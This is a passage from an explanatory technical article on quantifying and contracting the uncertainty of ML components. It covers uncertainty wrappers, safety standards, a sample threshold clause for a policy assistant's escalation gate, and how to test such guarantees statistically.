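Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) developed the uncertainty wrapper, a separate component that treats a model as a black box and estimates how likely its output is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes the wrapper as covering three sources of error: the model's own limitations, poor input quality and use outside the intended scope.

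To account for input quality, developers choose factors that people can understand, such as rain or a dirty camera lens. A decision tree uses these factors to divide past inputs into groups with similar error rates. Developers then calibrate each group on separate, representative data, and the wrapper outputs an upper bound on the group's error rate at a requested confidence level.

The bound depends on the amount of evidence as well as on the observed rate. If the policy assistant was wrong on 2 of 50 drafts in one group and on 20 of 500 in another, both groups have an error rate of 4%, but the upper bounds at 95% confidence are about 12% and 5.8%. With a limit of 10%, the gate could rely on the score for the second group but not for the first, which the error rate alone would not show.

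A decision tree can give two nearly identical inputs very different uncertainty estimates. In pedestrian detection, for example, a change in distance from 14.9 to 15.1 metres may move an image into another group. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives in a driving simulator. Random forests were the most promising on the Brier score, but all five were harder to interpret and slower to run than a single tree.

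For an upper bound, understating the error is worse than overstating it. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) therefore splits the calibration part of the Brier score into overconfidence and underconfidence. An acceptance test for a contract could set a limit only on overconfidence.

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) specifies what should happen after a component reports its uncertainty. In the simplest design, the next component replaces a value with a safe default whenever the value's uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit. Other designs let the limit depend on the situation, or pass on the whole distribution so that the next component can choose a cautious enough value.

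In the simulation, one vehicle follows another. The rear vehicle has to estimate the front vehicle's road grip, because more grip lets the front vehicle stop sooner. The uncertainty refers only to the dangerous error, underestimating the grip. The table shows the average safe distance for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

| Information used | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Worst-case grip only | 14.67 m |
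| Estimate with one uncertainty value fixed at design time | 13.73 m |
| Estimate and its current uncertainty, fixed limit | 12.65 m |
| Estimate and its current uncertainty, limit depends on the situation | 12.31 m |
| Whole distribution, fixed limit | 10.64 m |
| Whole distribution, limit depends on the situation | 10.36 m |

Passing on the whole distribution saved about 2 metres, while adapting the limit saved only about 0.3. However, the simulation assumed the distributions and gave every design exact knowledge of them. The limits were also very strict, at 1 in 100,000 with a supervising driver and 1 in a million without. Showing that a real estimate meets the looser limit would take about 300,000 independent cases without a dangerous error.

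### Enforcing the terms in software

A written contract has no effect if a programmer drops the uncertainty when passing a value on. Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley addressed this in 2014 with `Uncertain<T>`, a data type that holds a distribution in place of a single value. Calculations on such values produce new distributions. When the program reaches a condition, such as whether one value exceeds another, it draws samples to estimate the probability that the condition is true. By default, it treats the condition as true if that is more likely than not, but the programmer can require a higher probability.

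Suppose the policy assistant estimates the cost of a trip at 950 euros, with a standard deviation of 100, and the limit is 1,000. If the program compared 950 with 1,000 as ordinary numbers, it would find the trip within the limit, despite a 31% chance that the trip costs more. With `Uncertain<T>`, the programmer could require a 95% probability that the cost is within the limit before the assistant approves the trip. The type preserves the uncertainty through the calculation, but it can't verify that the original distribution was accurate.

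Developers can also keep the threshold outside the model. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that outputs probabilities for "yes", "no" and "to be decided". A separate, versioned policy turns these probabilities into a decision. For each case, the system records the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final decision, so a reviewer can reconstruct why the system acted. The organisation can raise a threshold during an audit without retraining the model.

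With such records, a team could apply a proposed threshold to last month's drafts and count how many it would have held. The records alone would not show how many of those drafts were wrong. Chandrasekaran reports an accuracy of 82.6% on 44,597 test cases, but the evaluation comes from the company that built the model and doesn't test whether the separate policy led to better decisions in use.

### What standards and laws require

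Groß and colleagues note that under safety standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems in general, engineers usually estimate failure probabilities at design time, not during operation. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, developers must not divide driving situations so finely that the required safety level drops inappropriately. This rule also matters for contracts. Without it, a team could split a risky situation into many rare ones and argue that each hardly matters.

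Developers following ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, derive safety requirements for the AI components and argue that the components meet them. They can use an uncertainty estimate as part of that argument.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The 2023 risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and recommends reporting performance together with measures of uncertainty. Both texts address the tested performance of a whole system, and neither prescribes an uncertainty value for each output or a test of whether such a value suits the decision it triggers. An organisation that wants those guarantees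 has to write them into its own contracts.

### A sample clause for the policy assistant

The clause below covers the score that the verifier passes to the escalation gate. It uses the losses and the weekly workload from earlier sections: 800 drafts with an error probability of 0.01, 100 with 0.20 and 100 with 0.35.

| Item | Term |
|---|---|
| Object | The probability that the finished draft is wrong, taking into account the question, the retrieved passages and their coverage |
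| Permitted decisions | Send the draft or hold it for the reviewer. The gate may not use the score to call another model or to approve an action such as cancelling an order |
| Population | Staff questions about the current travel and purchasing policies, with at most 15% concerning contractors |
| Costs | 10 for a wrong answer, 2 for a review and 2.5 for declining. The reviewer gets 5% of held drafts wrong |
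| Threshold | Hold a draft if the score is above 0.15 |
| Accepted-case error | Fewer than 2% of sent drafts are wrong, shown at 95% confidence |
| Maximum regret | 0.10 per draft |
| Expiry | When the model, prompt, search method or verifier changes, and after six months in any case |
| Fallback | Hold up to 50 drafts a day for the reviewer. Decline the other questions and link to the policy document |

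The first two items guard against the three handoff failures in the previous section. They correspond to the object and role that Xia and colleagues record for every signal, and they give a later developer a reason to pause before using the score for something else.

The threshold is 0.15, lower than the 0.25 that the costs imply, because a threshold of 0.25 would give an error rate of 3.1% among sent drafts, above the 2% limit. At 0.15, the gate also holds the drafts with an error probability of 0.20, and the error rate falls to 1%. The average loss rises from 0.53 to 0.58, so the regret is 0.05 per draft. Writing both limits into the clause shows the conflict between the error rate and the costs. The reviewer's load doubles to 200 drafts a week, or 40 a day, which is within the limit of 50.

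A team can check the population item while the system runs. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a score that measures how far a batch of inputs differs from the training data and converts the distance into an expected loss of accuracy. For a model trained on traffic signs, ten batches of traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00. This was an easy test because house numbers look very different from traffic signs. The score describes whole batches, so it could reveal an influx of unfamiliar questions but not one on its own.

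### Testing the clause

To test the limit on accepted-case error, a person checks a random sample of sent drafts. If 2% of sent drafts were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n independent drafts would be 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 149. If the person checks 149 drafts and finds no errors, they can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%.

This is the smallest possible test, and a good component will often fail it. The table shows larger tests that give the same 95% confidence but allow some errors.

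| Errors allowed | Drafts to check | Chance of passing if 0.5% are wrong | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 32% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% | 46% |
| 5 | 523 | 95% | 58% |

In the example, 1% of sent drafts are wrong, so the assistant would fail the smallest test nearly four times out of five. For a 90% chance of passing, the team would need to check about 1,300 drafts. It also has to choose the size of the test beforehand. If it checks 149 drafts, finds an error and then checks another 87 to try to pass the larger test, a bad component gets two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

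The drafts must be independent. If one confusing email leads 60 people to ask the same question, their drafts are likely to be right or wrong together, so they provide little more evidence than one draft. The result also applies only to the mix of questions in the sample. About 15 of the 149 drafts might concern contractors, and finding no errors in those 15 shows only that the error rate for those questions is below about 18%. A 2% guarantee for contractors would require at least 149 drafts about contractors.

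Regret is harder to test because nobody can observe the true error probabilities. A team can instead compare the gate's average loss with that of another threshold or measure on the same marked drafts, but rare errors with a loss of 10 make these averages noisy. With a 1% error rate, the average loss from 149 sent drafts has a standard error of about 0.08, almost as large as the regret that the clause allows. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take about 1,600 drafts.

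### When the costs are unknown

Few organisations can say what a wrong answer costs them. But a range is often enough. Suppose the team knows that a review costs 2 and that the reviewer gets 5% of drafts wrong, but not the loss e from a wrong answer. Holding a draft with error probability p is worthwhile if

e × (p − 0.05) > 2.

This is true for the drafts at 0.35 when e is above 6.7, and for those at 0.20 when e is above 13.3. A threshold of 0.25 is therefore right for any loss e between 6.7 and 13.3. The organisation only has to decide whether a wrong answer is between about three and seven times as bad as a review.

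An error limit implies a cost for wrong answers, just as a threshold does. The 2% limit forces the gate to hold the drafts at 0.20, which makes sense on cost grounds only if a wrong answer costs more than 13.3. The organisation may have good reasons for the limit, such as a legal duty or the loss of trust after repeated errors, but the clause should state them so that someone can reconsider the limit later.

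Component developers can leave the choice of threshold to users if they report enough detail. Chandrasekaran reports the errors for each class and the effect of different thresholds, and leaves users to judge how serious each error is in their own application. Whoever sets the threshold still needs the authority to make that judgment, which the developer of a verifier rarely has.

### When the contract goes stale

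Every guarantee in the clause refers to past data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that exchangeability might not hold in practice, and the earlier section on change gave several reasons why. An expiry date requires the team to renew the evidence, and the events listed in the clause reveal some changes before then.

If the clause expired without a replacement, the daily loss would rise from about 116 to 500. The assistant now answers about 200 questions a day, with an average loss of 0.58. After expiry, the reviewer could handle 50 drafts and the assistant would decline the other 150 questions, with a loss of 2.5 for each review or refusal. The team should therefore run a new model alongside the old one and test it before the switch. For a hosted model, the contract with the provider should fix a version or require notice before any change.

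The team may also be unable to renew the whole contract after every small change. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a separate guarantee for each type of situation, so developers can update one as results arrive without changing the others. Each guarantee divides its weight among success, failure and lack of evidence. With the usual setting for two outcomes, the share for lack of evidence is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observed results. If the assistant was right on 94 of 98 employee questions and 7 of 8 contractor questions, that share is 0.02 for employees and 0.20 for contractors.

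When the system isn't sure which situation it is in, it divides the new result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. Herd and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on an object detector for road scenes. They haven't yet tested how to combine the contracts of several components, as the policy assistant would need to do.

Continual updating also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant. Suppose the old model was wrong on 20 of 1,000 drafts and its replacement is wrong on 10%. After 200 more drafts, the combined record would contain about 40 errors in 1,200, or 3.3%, a third of the new model's true rate. The team should discard the old counts after a model change, or at least give them much less weight.
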